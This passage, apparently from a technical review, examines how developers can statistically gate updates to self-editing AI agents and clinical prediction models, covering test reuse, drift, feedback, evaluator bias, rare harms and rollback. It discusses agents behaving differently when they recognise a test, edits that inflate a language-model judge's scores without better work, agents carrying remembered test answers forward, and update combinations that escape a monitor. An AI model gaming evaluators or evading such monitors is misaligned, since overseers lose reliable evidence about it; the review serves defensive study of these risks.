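Feng and colleagues then used real intensive-care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. The developer trained the first model on 40 hospital admissions and kept retraining it as more arrived. The gate tested up to 15 versions on 500 other admissions. It required a higher AUC and an average predicted risk within five percentage points of the actual rate. Over 40 runs, the methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at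 first and then slowed down.

The models in these experiments are much simpler than a language-model agent, and no run had more than 50 proposals. The recycling results also depend on most candidates being good, since a long series of rejections leaves nothing to recycle.

### The cost in data

Wu and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the sample size each option needs. The table assumes a true gain of five percentage points, 80% power, very noisy scores and a family-wise error rate of 5% divided equally, with no recycling.

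| Option | Tasks needed for 10 proposals | Tasks needed for 100 proposals | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks for each candidate | 102,000 | 1.3 million | New tasks keep coming from the same population |
| One test set, yes-or-no verdicts | 15,600 | 76,400 | The proposer learns only the verdicts |
| Random draws from a fixed pool | The size of the pool | The size of the pool | Performance on the pool is what matters |
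| Reused tasks with an assumed limit on bias | The size of the pool | The size of the pool | The limit is large enough |

Reusing a test set and reporting only yes-or-no verdicts takes far fewer tasks than using fresh tasks for each proposal. The tree for 100 proposals contains about 10³⁰ hypotheses, but the number of tasks needed depends on the logarithm of that number. In the long run, each extra proposal adds about 600 tasks to the test set, while a fresh test needs at least 10,000.

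Checking the evaluator as well can require even more fresh data. For every candidate, Lonkar draws a second sample to compare the evaluator's scores with those of a more trusted procedure. In his simulation, good candidates were 25 points better than the incumbent on the main measure. With 5,000 tasks in each sample and an unbiased evaluator, the gate accepted only 52.6% of them. With 20,000 it accepted them all, but this took 80,000 scored comparisons per candidate, because there were two measures and two samples for each.

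Drawing test tasks at random from a fixed pool avoids the need for new ones. If the developer freezes the candidate before each draw, the draw gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average score on the pool, whatever the developer has already learned. But an agent that had memorised every answer in the pool would score perfectly, and that score wouldn't show how well it handles other tasks. Even if the agent has memorised nothing, the pool may not represent the tasks it meets in general use. If two versions disagree on a tenth of tasks, the difference between their average scores on a pool of 200 estimates the difference in general use with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and repeated draws from the same pool can't reduce that error.

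Assuming a limit on bias, as TRUST does, extends the guarantee beyond the pool, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as the assumption. The one-bit method needs no such assumption, because the tree mathematically limits what the verdicts can reveal. In this respect, reusing test data is an easier problem than operational bias, where nobody can list all the ways doctors might react.

### When the proposer takes the test

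A drug sponsor can run a trial without seeing the interim results because the drug is already finished, but a self-editing agent needs feedback to improve. Lonkar therefore divides the data into three parts. The agent can learn freely from development tasks and use validation tasks to compare designs. Audit tasks stay hidden until the candidate is frozen, and the agent learns only the verdict from the audit. Logs record which audit tasks each candidate attempted and whether the agent saw any of the results.

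A committee cannot keep the verdict on a change secret from the agent, because an accepted change becomes part of the agent. The agent also sees how the change works in practice. Platform trials have a similar problem when they publish results for one treatment while still recruiting patients to the shared control group. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* warns that patients recruited before and after publication may differ.

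Under the one-bit method, the agent can learn from use if the users' tasks are separate from the test tasks, because it then learns about its work in general, not about the quirks of the test set. The argument for counting 1,023 hypotheses still holds when the proposer uses any such outside information. It fails if the developer builds the test set from the same user sessions that the agent remembers or trains on.

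A more serious difference is that the agent reads the test tasks while attempting them. Unlike a drug, which carries nothing from one trial to the next, an agent may save notes, memories or logs that its next version can read. A single remembered task can reveal far more than one bit. The developer therefore has to run each test on an isolated copy of the agent and then delete everything the copy wrote.

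The length of a test can reveal information, just as a revised sample size can. Suppose a betting gate can accept a candidate at any of ten points in a test, and the agent can see when the gate accepts. Each test then has eleven possible outcomes instead of two, and ten proposals make a tree of about 2.6 billion hypotheses instead of 1,023. The developer can avoid this by announcing every verdict on a fixed schedule. Lonkar's useful distinction between "rejected" and "inconclusive" would also enlarge the tree, to 29,524 hypotheses, if the agent saw the label and the developer reused the test data.

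Not all of these defences work equally well for agents. A separate evaluator can do the work of a monitoring committee, provided the agent can't edit the evaluator. The hypothetical updates suit regular retraining, such as Composer's, but not an agent that invents its own edits, because nobody can specify beforehand what it would have proposed. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use. No correction for reused data fixes this, and fresh tasks help only if they look like real work.

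Fresh tasks still protect best against earlier leaks, since they don't share the accidental quirks of the old test set. If fresh tasks are limited, a developer could save them for edits that might do serious harm and test the other edits on an old set with yes-or-no verdicts.

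## When a change alters the evidence used to judge it

A gate can wrongly accept or reject a change even when the change is tested on fresh tasks. The world may change after the test, the system may influence the outcomes that later serve as its test data, or an edit may make answers look better to the evaluator without improving them. An error budget doesn't cover these problems, because it limits only mistakes due to chance.

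### Drift, feedback and evaluator error

Distribution shift, or drift, is a change over time in the cases a system handles. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a program trained on records from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit. When researchers ran it on records from 2018 to 2023, it was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a version retrained every six months. The original program's performance fell mainly between 2020 and 2022. Retraining every three months resulted in 85.7% accuracy, no better than retraining every six.

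Feedback occurs when a system changes the outcomes in the data it later receives. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a program that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor who sees a warning gives fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure may never fall. Suppose 60 of 100 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and treatment protects 30 of those 60. The program's forecast of 60% was correct for untreated patients, but only 30% deteriorate, so the forecast looks twice as high as it should be.

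Evaluator error matters when a change affects the scores but not the quality of the work. Suppose an agent edits its prompt so that every report ends with a confident summary. A language model grading the reports may give them higher scores even though the work is the same. Preventing the agent from editing the evaluator doesn't prevent this, because the edit affects only the reports.

More recent data can help with drift, but they don't correct a biased evaluator. Retraining the blood-pressure program on recent data can make feedback worse if the program learns that treated patients were never in danger.

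### Approving updates while conditions drift

An approval rule that requires strong evidence may accept a version just as it goes out of date, while one that accepts quickly lets in bad versions even when conditions are stable. The right balance depends on how fast conditions change, which the developer may not know. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes L2A ("learning to approve"), a method that tries several approval rules at once and gradually favours those that work.

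One of these rules accepts every new version immediately. Another uses repeated t-tests, a standard way of comparing averages, and picks the version with the best record. A third, MarkovHedge, is designed for conditions that may change in the most damaging way. The most cautious rule abstains from every prediction, so a human expert has to handle every case.

L2A begins by giving the rules equal weight. The program in use blends the versions the rules favour, and sometimes abstains. After each round, L2A uses a batch of correctly labelled cases to measure each rule's loss, or average error, and multiplies the rule's weight by

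e^(−λ × loss)

where λ sets the speed of learning. In Feng's simulations λ averaged 1.6. At that speed, a rule with a loss of 0.1 per round has about 25 times the weight of a rule with a loss of 0.3 after ten rounds.

Abstaining has a fixed cost, δ, which represents the expense of consulting the expert. L2A's guarantee is that

expected average loss over the whole run ≤ δ + ε

where ε is a margin chosen beforehand. The developer may propose anything, and conditions may even react to the program in use. But the proof assumes a known limit on how far any version's loss can move from its recent average.

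This guarantee is weaker than a limit on false acceptances because it limits only the average loss. Feng set δ equal to the original program's loss and ε to 60% of δ. If the original loss was 0.10, the limit would be 0.16, and L2A could meet it with a loss of 0.11 in half the rounds and 0.21 in the other half. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* also warns that guarantees of this kind don't show that the changing program is better for every group of patients or at every moment.

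Feng ran simulations of 50 rounds with 75 labelled cases each. The t-test rule did well in stable conditions but poorly when conditions shifted every time it accepted a version. MarkovHedge did the opposite. A form of L2A that chose among 12 rules matched or beat the best of four fixed rules in all four settings. It learned to abstain more often when shifts were damaging than when conditions were stable.

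L2A had less of an advantage on real data. On ten years of intensive-care records, the loss of a program that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 when the program was left unchanged. L2A and the t-test rule kept the average loss at around 0.08, but accepting every quarterly update did better, at 0.075. When the task was to predict star ratings from Yelp reviews, the t-test rule did best and L2A came close. L2A therefore looks most useful as a safeguard for a developer who doesn't know what conditions to expect.

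It also needs a correct label for every case in its monitoring sample, and experts whose performance doesn't get worse. If a new disease causes both the doctors and the program to make more mistakes, the penalty for abstaining is no longer fixed.

### Predictions that change outcomes

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as distribution shift in response to deploying a predictive model. For example, a navigation app may correctly identify the fastest route, but so many drivers then take it that it becomes slow. Other predictions reinforce themselves. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a website that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

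A gate can misjudge an update for this reason. Suppose the blood-pressure program gives the same forecast, θ, for every patient in a group, and doctors treat more intensively when it is higher. The share of patients who deteriorate is then

0.6 − 0.5θ

The incumbent forecasts a 60% risk of deterioration, doctors treat patients in response, and 30% deteriorate. A candidate retrained on these outcomes forecasts 30%. On the incumbent's data, the candidate's average squared error is 0.21 and the incumbent's is 0.30, so the gate accepts the candidate. But doctors treat less when they see the lower forecast, and 45% of patients deteriorate. The candidate's squared error rises to 0.27, which is still better than the incumbent's 0.30, even though 50% more patients deteriorate.

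Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with an identity:

error after deployment = error on the incumbent's data + change in error caused by deployment

Here 0.27 = 0.21 + 0.06. A test on the incumbent's data measures only the 0.21. More of this data would make that estimate more precise but would provide no information about the 0.06.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, even when the gate has its true value after deployment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a program can stay accurate while its use harms patients. If doctors withhold a useful treatment from patients the program predicts will do badly, those patients do badly and the program appears to have been right. Conversely, a program may become worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients because doctors protect the high-risk ones.

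Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, the developers of version 4 had to consider that family doctors could already see version 3's scores and might act on them. If a doctor keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the records make the patient look low-risk. A new version trained on those records could stop flagging the people the old one was helping.

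*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem for a program that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can arrange follow-up appointments for patients at high risk. If they do this mainly for the patients the program flags, fewer of those patients return, and the program's warnings look less reliable than they were.

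A hospital can correct statistically for the effect of follow-up appointments if doctors leave some patients flagged as high-risk without one, for reasons the hospital has recorded. If every flagged patient gets an appointment, the hospital has no comparison for what would have happened without one. Randomly assigning patients to follow-up or ordinary discharge would provide that comparison, but some flagged patients would then go without an appointment.

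A developer may first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a test for this, called OP-AB, which gives a yes-or-no answer after intervening on a set number of cases. The paper also describes how to repeat the test, since the influence of predictions may change over time.

### When repeated retraining settles down

The blood-pressure example needn't end with the first update. The developer can retrain on the new outcomes, which change again in response. The table follows this process for the mild response above and for a stronger one, in which the share who deteriorate is 0.6 − 1.2θ, but never below zero:

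| Retraining round | Forecast, mild response | Patients who deteriorate | Forecast, strong response | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 37.5% | 60% | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 41.3% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 39.4% | 60% | 0% |

With the mild response, the forecast approaches 40%, where it matches the outcome it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, because the data collected while it is in use give no reason to change it. With the strong response, the forecast swings back and forth forever.

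A theorem from 2020 gives a condition under which retraining settles down:

ε < γ/β

In this formula, ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data can move per unit of change in the model. The curvature, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. The smoothness constant, β, measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error.

For a forecast θ and an outcome z, the squared error is (θ − z)², and its slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − z). The slope changes by two for each unit of change in either θ or z, so γ and β are both 2 and their ratio is 1. The mild response, with a sensitivity of 0.5, therefore meets the condition, while the strong response, with a sensitivity of 1.2, does not.

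The theorem also bounds the number of rounds this takes. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 for the mild response. The forecast starts 20 points above the stable point and is 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points away after the first four rounds.

The program can settle on a stable forecast without improving. At the stable forecast of 40%, more patients deteriorate than under the original forecast of 60%. The stable model also may not minimize prediction error. A forecast of 42.5% would have a slightly lower squared error because it leads doctors to treat more patients, which makes outcomes a little easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

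The theorem also guarantees that retraining will converge only if the error function has the required curvature and smoothness and the data are not too sensitive. These conditions make it hard to apply to an agent that rewrites its own prompts, because editing one sentence can change the agent's behaviour abruptly.

### An allowance for the effect of the change

SEA, the system that Sengupta published in July 2026, tries to account for feedback within the gate. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same batch of tasks at the same time, with matching random settings. The gate calculates a lower limit on the candidate's average gain that stays valid however often anyone checks it. It then accepts the candidate only if

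lower limit on the gain − ε × W₁ ≥ −tolerance

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount the incumbent's scores would have to move to become the candidate's. Here ε again stands for sensitivity.

Suppose the candidate scores eight points higher on every task, the gate uses a lower limit of three points, and the tolerance is zero. W₁ is then eight points. If ε is 0.25, the gate subtracts two points and accepts the candidate. If ε is 0.5, it subtracts four points and rejects the candidate.

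The choice of ε can therefore decide the result. W₁ is never smaller than the difference between the average scores, so if ε is 1 or more, the allowance is at least as large as the measured gain. With zero tolerance, no candidate can pass, however many tasks the gate uses.

The allowance can also fail to cover the feedback it is meant for. Because both versions attempt the same tasks, W₁ measures only how differently they score now. If the candidate scores the same as the incumbent but later drives away users with difficult problems, W₁ is zero and so is the allowance.

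Sengupta offers no proof for the complete gate because the published theorems behind its parts don't cover an agent that proposes its own edits and changes the conditions under which the gate judges them. The developer has to assume a value for ε because no method of estimating it during use comes with a guarantee. The gate also widens its error margin if the incumbent's scores show a trend over time, but that correction comes from work on changes the agent didn't cause. As Sengupta points out, breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

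The main coding results test the system without its gate, which Sengupta left out because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the rest of the system. The remaining components included a search through small code changes and tests that the model wrote from each bug's description. On 52 software problems, GPT-5.5 solved 29 with the surrounding framework but none of the algorithms, and 34 with the full set. GLM 5.2 went from 24 to 28.

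Even this evidence is weak, because each figure comes from a single run. Sengupta ran the gate by itself once with GPT-5.5. The gate accepted no edits, so the agent had the same configuration that had solved 29 problems, but this time it solved 36. Sengupta correctly attributes the difference to luck. If two runs of the same configuration can differ by seven problems, the full system's gain of five could also be luck.

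### A judge that favours the new version

An evaluator can score the incumbent accurately but score a candidate too high because it writes in a different style. Lonkar therefore draws a second sample for each candidate, the calibration sample. The ordinary evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as human graders who don't know which version produced each answer, each score both the incumbent and the candidate on this sample.

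The evaluator's bias is the amount by which it exaggerates the candidate's lead, compared with the trusted procedure. The gate subtracts an upper limit on this bias from a lower limit on the lead in the main test:

lower limit on the real gain = lower limit on the evaluator's lead − upper limit on the evaluator's bias

In Lonkar's simulation, harmful candidates were ten points worse than the incumbent on the main measure, and the gate required an improvement of at least five points. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points, harmful ones appeared 15 points better than the incumbent. Without calibration, the gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates. Each candidate had an even chance of being harmful, so about three series would have contained no harmful candidates, and the gate probably failed in every series that did contain one. With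 calibration, the gate accepted no harmful candidates.

The difference depended on the size of the bias. When the evaluator overrated candidates by only ten points, harmful ones looked equal to the incumbent rather than better, and even the uncalibrated gate rejected them all. The simulation shows that calibration can correct a large bias, but it does not show how common such a bias is in practice.

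Calibration also fails if its tasks don't represent those in the main test. Lonkar tested a case in which the evaluator overrated harmful candidates by 25 points in the main test but by only five in the calibration sample. Subtracting five points from an apparent lead of 15 still left an estimated gain of about ten, so the gate accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series, even with 100,000 tasks in each sample.

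The method needs many trusted scores. Under Lonkar's formula, detecting a gain ten points above the required minimum with three measures takes 67,651 calibration tasks for each measure of the first candidate, plus 16,913 in the main test. By the same formula, a gate that relied only on the trusted procedure would need about 4,200 tasks. Calibration would be worthwhile only if the evaluator's bias varied much less from task to task than the versions' scores do, and if the gate used a statistical method that took advantage of this.

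### Running both versions at once

Drift also affects clinical trials. Doctors may get better at treating a disease, or the patients who enrol in winter may be sicker than those who enrol in summer. If researchers compared this year's patients on a new drug with last year's patients on the old one, they might credit the drug with an improvement it didn't cause. To avoid this, they randomly assign patients to groups treated over the same period, so that any trend affects both groups.

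A software developer can do the same by splitting incoming tasks at random between the incumbent and the candidate. But a gradual rollout can bring the problem back. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and there are 1,000 tasks a week. In the first week, the candidate gets 10% of the tasks, and both versions succeed 60% of the time. In the second week, the tasks are easier, the candidate gets half of them, and both versions succeed 80% of the time. Over the two weeks, the candidate's success rate is 76.7% and the incumbent's is 67.1%. The candidate seems almost ten points better only because a larger share of its tasks came from the easier week.

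The developer can avoid this by comparing the versions within each week and then combining the differences. Trials that assign more patients to the treatment that seems to be working need the same precaution.

Random assignment also deals with feedback that stays within a single case. A hospital could randomly choose which version's forecast each patient's doctor sees, and count how many patients deteriorate. In the blood-pressure example, 30% would deteriorate with the incumbent and 45% with the candidate, so the gate would reject the candidate if its decision were based on these rates. It couldn't rely on squared error, because the candidate would still score better on that measure.

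Running the candidate silently in the background is safer for patients and can reveal crashes or absurd forecasts, but it can't measure how the candidate's forecasts would change treatment. Doctors would respond only to the incumbent's forecasts, so the outcomes would still result from treatment guided by the incumbent.

Comparing versions side by side is less reliable when the two groups affect each other. A navigation app may keep a new route clear by sending 1% of drivers along it, but jam the road by sending everyone. A doctor who gets useful warnings from one version may become more willing to trust the other. Vaccine trials have a related problem because vaccinated people can also protect the control group from infection.

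A developer can reduce this problem by assigning whole cities or hospitals to one version, but the test then needs many more cases. Suppose 20 hospitals provide 500 patients each, and outcomes for patients at the same hospital are slightly correlated, at 0.02. The 10,000 patients provide only about as much information as 910 independent ones. The test still won't reveal effects that appear only after it ends, such as doctors gradually becoming dependent on the warnings.

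Side-by-side testing also can't remove a bias that favours one version. Blinding doesn't help as it does in many drug trials, because an AI evaluator has to read the answer, which contains the style it may overrate. The developer therefore needs a better evaluator or some form of calibration.

Some edits also make direct comparison impossible by changing which tools the agent can use or which tasks it can attempt. Lonkar suggests random assignment or matched groups of tasks in these cases, with a statistical method suited to that design.

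Even a fair comparison covers only the period when it is run. Lonkar suggests that an organisation might suspend automatic updates after a substantial shift and collect a new test set, but warns that shift detectors can raise false alarms or miss subtle changes. The developer could also keep a small, randomly chosen share of users on the old version after accepting a new one. Comparing the two groups could show whether the new version's advantage later disappeared, but users on the old version would have to wait for any real improvement.

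## Rare, combined and irreversible harms

A fair comparison on realistic tasks can still miss a serious but rare failure. Suppose an agent manages customer accounts, and an update raises the share of tasks it completes from 80% to 85%. The update also makes the agent delete the wrong customer's records once in every 10,000 tasks. A test with 2,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing no deletion, and a single deletion would lower the candidate's score by only 0.05 percentage points. The gate will almost certainly accept the update. If the agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, about ten customers a day will lose their records.

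The developer could count each deletion as heavily as 1,000 failed tasks. The true average would then fall by ten points, more than the five gained. But most tests of 2,000 tasks would still contain no deletion, so the penalty usually wouldn't apply.

Averages over several runs can hide damage too. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that when agents rewrite themselves, severe losses of ability tend to occur in a few runs even as average performance rises. Safeguards reduced harmful commits (changes the agent should not have kept) from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%.

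### The rule of three

If a failure has probability p on each task, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, a developer can therefore rule out any failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

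In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have done more than 30 operations without a disaster estimate the upper limit of its rate by dividing 3 by the number of operations. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only rates above 3%. Studies that find no serious side effects seldom report such a limit, according to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997).

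An edit may introduce a failure that the incumbent never had, so each change needs its own trials. To be 95% confident in the limits for all of 100 changes, the developer has to test each one at the 0.05% level, which takes about 7.6/p trials instead of 3/p:

| Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free trials for a single change | For each of 100 changes | For all 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 760 | 76,000 |
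| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 7.6 million | 760 million |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because a safe enough version can still fail a trial by chance. A version with half the tolerated failure rate would get through the trials for a single change without a failure only 22% of the time. A version with a tenth of the tolerated rate would do so 74% of the time.

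Finding three million realistic, independent tasks may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. A thousand copies of an agent could finish three million one-minute tasks in about two days. Thousands of variations on each of 500 requests could supply that many tasks, but they would reveal little about how the agent handles other kinds of request.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against relying on conservative 95% limits and recommends combining the data with what is already known. This seems reasonable for a small edit to a well-tested system, but the result may depend mostly on the assumption that the candidate behaves like the incumbent, which the test is supposed to check. Suppose the developer counts the incumbent's record as 27,000 failure-free trials of the candidate. With 3,000 new failure-free trials, the upper limit would then be 0.01% instead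 of 0.1%, but nine-tenths of the evidence would come from that assumption.

### Testing safety separately from performance

A gate can test for harm separately from performance, so that better performance can't offset harm. This approach grew out of research on reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that lets the user choose a minimum level of performance and an error probability, δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one promising policy and the rest to test it. If the test doesn't show with confidence 1 − δ that the policy meets the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

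The algorithm can estimate how well a new policy would perform before anyone uses it, by giving more weight to past records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If a record contains ten actions and the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of them, that record's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few records can therefore dominate the estimate. The records also contain no evidence about actions that the old policy never took.

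*Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's limit on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the limit for a single round. If δ is 5%, the corrected limit reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so repeated safety tests need an error budget just as performance tests do.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method to other harms that a user can measure. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

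P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g measures how far that solution exceeds the permitted harm. The algorithm searches for the best-performing solution that it predicts will pass a test on held-out data, then runs that test.

Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The program adjusted the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common or severe on average. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar worse, even though this lowered its score. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

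### What a safety constraint can promise

A δ of 5% means that the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a solution that breaks the constraint. It doesn't limit harm to 5% of cases, because g determines how much harm the constraint permits. If g is the rate of a rare harm minus one in a million, the developer still needs about three million harmless cases to pass the test at the 5% level.

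The constraint may also limit only the average harm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied a Seldonian test to language models. They trained a second model to score how harmful each reply is, and required the average score to stay below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero, 99% of replies score −5 and 1% score +20. The average is −4.75, so the model passes easily even though one reply in a hundred is very harmful.

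Chittepu and colleagues tested the guarantee with δ set to 10% and found no unsafe models in 30 trials. By the rule of three, that is only just enough trials to rule out a failure rate above 10%. They didn't test how well the guarantee holds when users change what they ask, and they acknowledge that it assumes the mix of prompts stays the same. People who rephrase a dangerous request to get past a model's safeguards would break that assumption.

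A limit on the probability of a violation is more useful for rare harms than a limit on average harm. *SMC-ES* (2026) certifies such a limit for control policies. With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the chance that a policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a stated reward in a new scenario is at most ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a certified policy could still have a one-in-a-million failure.

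Both kinds of constraint work only if somebody can define and measure the harm and the data represent real use. Thomas and colleagues say their framework doesn't prevent harms the user never considered. Returning no solution is safe only if the system already in use is safe, because a gate that rejects every candidate keeps the current system, including any undiscovered flaws.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm certifies its own solutions but can't regulate one that another algorithm trained. A developer can still use the algorithm's safety test on an edit the agent has written to itself, provided the agent has not seen the test data, but the test can only block a harmful edit, not make it safer.

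### Updates that are unsafe together

Suppose one update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. The agent's rules let the group use any account the agent knows about. Neither update does any harm alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

This example is based on one in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026). Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked for such failures in an agent built on the language model Qwen3-32B. Existing self-improvement methods generated updates to the agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, and none were designed to be harmful. For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update and with each one alone, and if each update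 alone preserved its ability to do the task.

They found 43 failures on three sets of tasks. The table also shows how many of these failures remained when a monitor checked selected actions before they took effect, and when it checked every action:

| Task set | Eligible tests | Unsafe together | Remaining with selective monitor | Remaining with every action checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 | 1 |
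| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 | 0 |

The failures show that testing updates one at a time is not enough, but the percentages don't show how common the problem is in practice, which Zhang and colleagues say they didn't set out to measure. The 18.2% comes from only 11 tests. The AgentDojo tests all used variations of one refund calculation and combined the same new tool with one of ten other updates, so a few bad combinations could account for all 22 failures.

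Testing every pair would not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update was safe alone and each pair was safe. Of these, 15 were among the 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and 3 were among the 578 on Agent Security Bench.

The number of combinations grows quickly. If an agent has n versions or entries in each of three components, there are 3n² + n³ ways to combine items from two or three of them. That is 1,300 combinations for n = 10 and just over a million for n = 100. Adding one item to an agent with ten in each component creates 120 new combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times would take 360,000 trials. Restricting which parts the agent may edit would reduce the number of combinations to check.

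Combinations within one component can also be harmful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's record of harmless tasks can make it more likely to act when it should refuse.

### What the monitor caught and missed

Zhang and colleagues' monitor keeps a map of items that might affect one another. When an update adds an item, the monitor looks for possible interactions with related items, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. During a task, the monitor tracks which items the agent is using. Once the agent is using every item in a mapped combination, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

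The monitor prevented 40 of the 43 failures. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Two existing methods that validate changes to the harness let 12 and 14 failures through. Such methods can miss a combination that never becomes active during validation.

The monitor can detect only combinations on its map. With a narrower search for related items, it missed four failures on AgentDojo instead of two. A wider search still missed two and increased the share of actions checked from 34% to 48%. Zhang and colleagues report results only for pairs, so it is unclear how many of the three-way failures the monitor would catch.

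The test also favoured the monitor, because its safety checker used the same criteria that the researchers had used to identify the failures. A developer can't write such precise criteria for a harm nobody has thought of. The monitor's effect on usefulness is also uncertain, because the comparison doesn't include an agent with no safety mechanism. With the monitor, the agent completed between 55% and 63% of the eligible tests, similar to its results when a checker examined every action.

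### Releasing to a few users first

Some failures will get through any test, so a developer can limit how many people they affect. In a canary release, a small share of users or tasks gets the new version first. Lonkar makes this a separate stage, after a candidate version passes the test and before it replaces the current one. The operator can also limit the candidate's tools, data, spending and running time. For an agent that can change records, Lonkar suggests running the candidate without letting it act, or requiring a person to approve its actions.

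Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day, an update causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks, and the operator takes a day to notice and stop it. A full release would cause about 100 failures in that time, while a 1% release would cause about one.

A canary release is much less useful for detecting very rare failures. Suppose the canary stage covers 10,000 tasks and the operator stops at the first serious failure. A version that fails once in 1,000 tasks will almost never get through, but one that fails once in 10,000 will get through 37% of the time, and one that fails once in a million will get through 99% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take three million tasks, or 300 days at 1% of traffic. Even a full release would need three days, long enough for 14 updates on Composer's five-hour cycle.

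Lonkar wants the operator to set the stopping conditions beforehand and to name who has authority to stop the release. Repeated checks need either a statistical method that allows for them or a simple fixed limit, such as stopping at the first unauthorised payment. The candidate must not change itself during the canary stage, because the operator would then be monitoring a version that never passed the test. Riskier changes should get a smaller release, stricter approval or both, according to categories set before the test. Lonkar has not tested these release rules.

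### What rollback cannot restore

Rolling back an agent to an earlier version can involve more than restoring an old prompt. Lonkar recommends saving the agent's configuration, tool versions and the information needed to restore its memory, and testing the recovery procedure before it is needed.

If the faulty version saved a false instruction in memory, the restored version may read it and repeat the mistake. Restoring an old copy of the memory removes the instruction, but also anything useful the agent has saved since that copy was made.

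Removing one bad update can also create an untested combination. Suppose the agent adopted updates A, B and C in that order, and the operator later finds that A is harmful. The gate tested B and C on an agent that already included A, so a version with only B and C is untested. Restoring the version from before A avoids this but loses the improvements from B and C.

Restoring the agent doesn't reverse its actions in the outside world. A company may be able to refund a mistaken charge or recover a deleted file from a backup, and Lonkar calls for planning such compensating actions in advance. But nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email, and a patient may already have taken the wrong dose. Before enabling the candidate, the operator therefore needs to identify irreversible actions and control them more strictly. Holding a payment for an hour, for example, leaves time to cancel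 it. Requiring a person's approval gives similar protection if that person has time to check properly. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists human oversight of safety-critical actions among the field's open problems, along with improving a harness without making anything worse.

### How drug trials limit exposure

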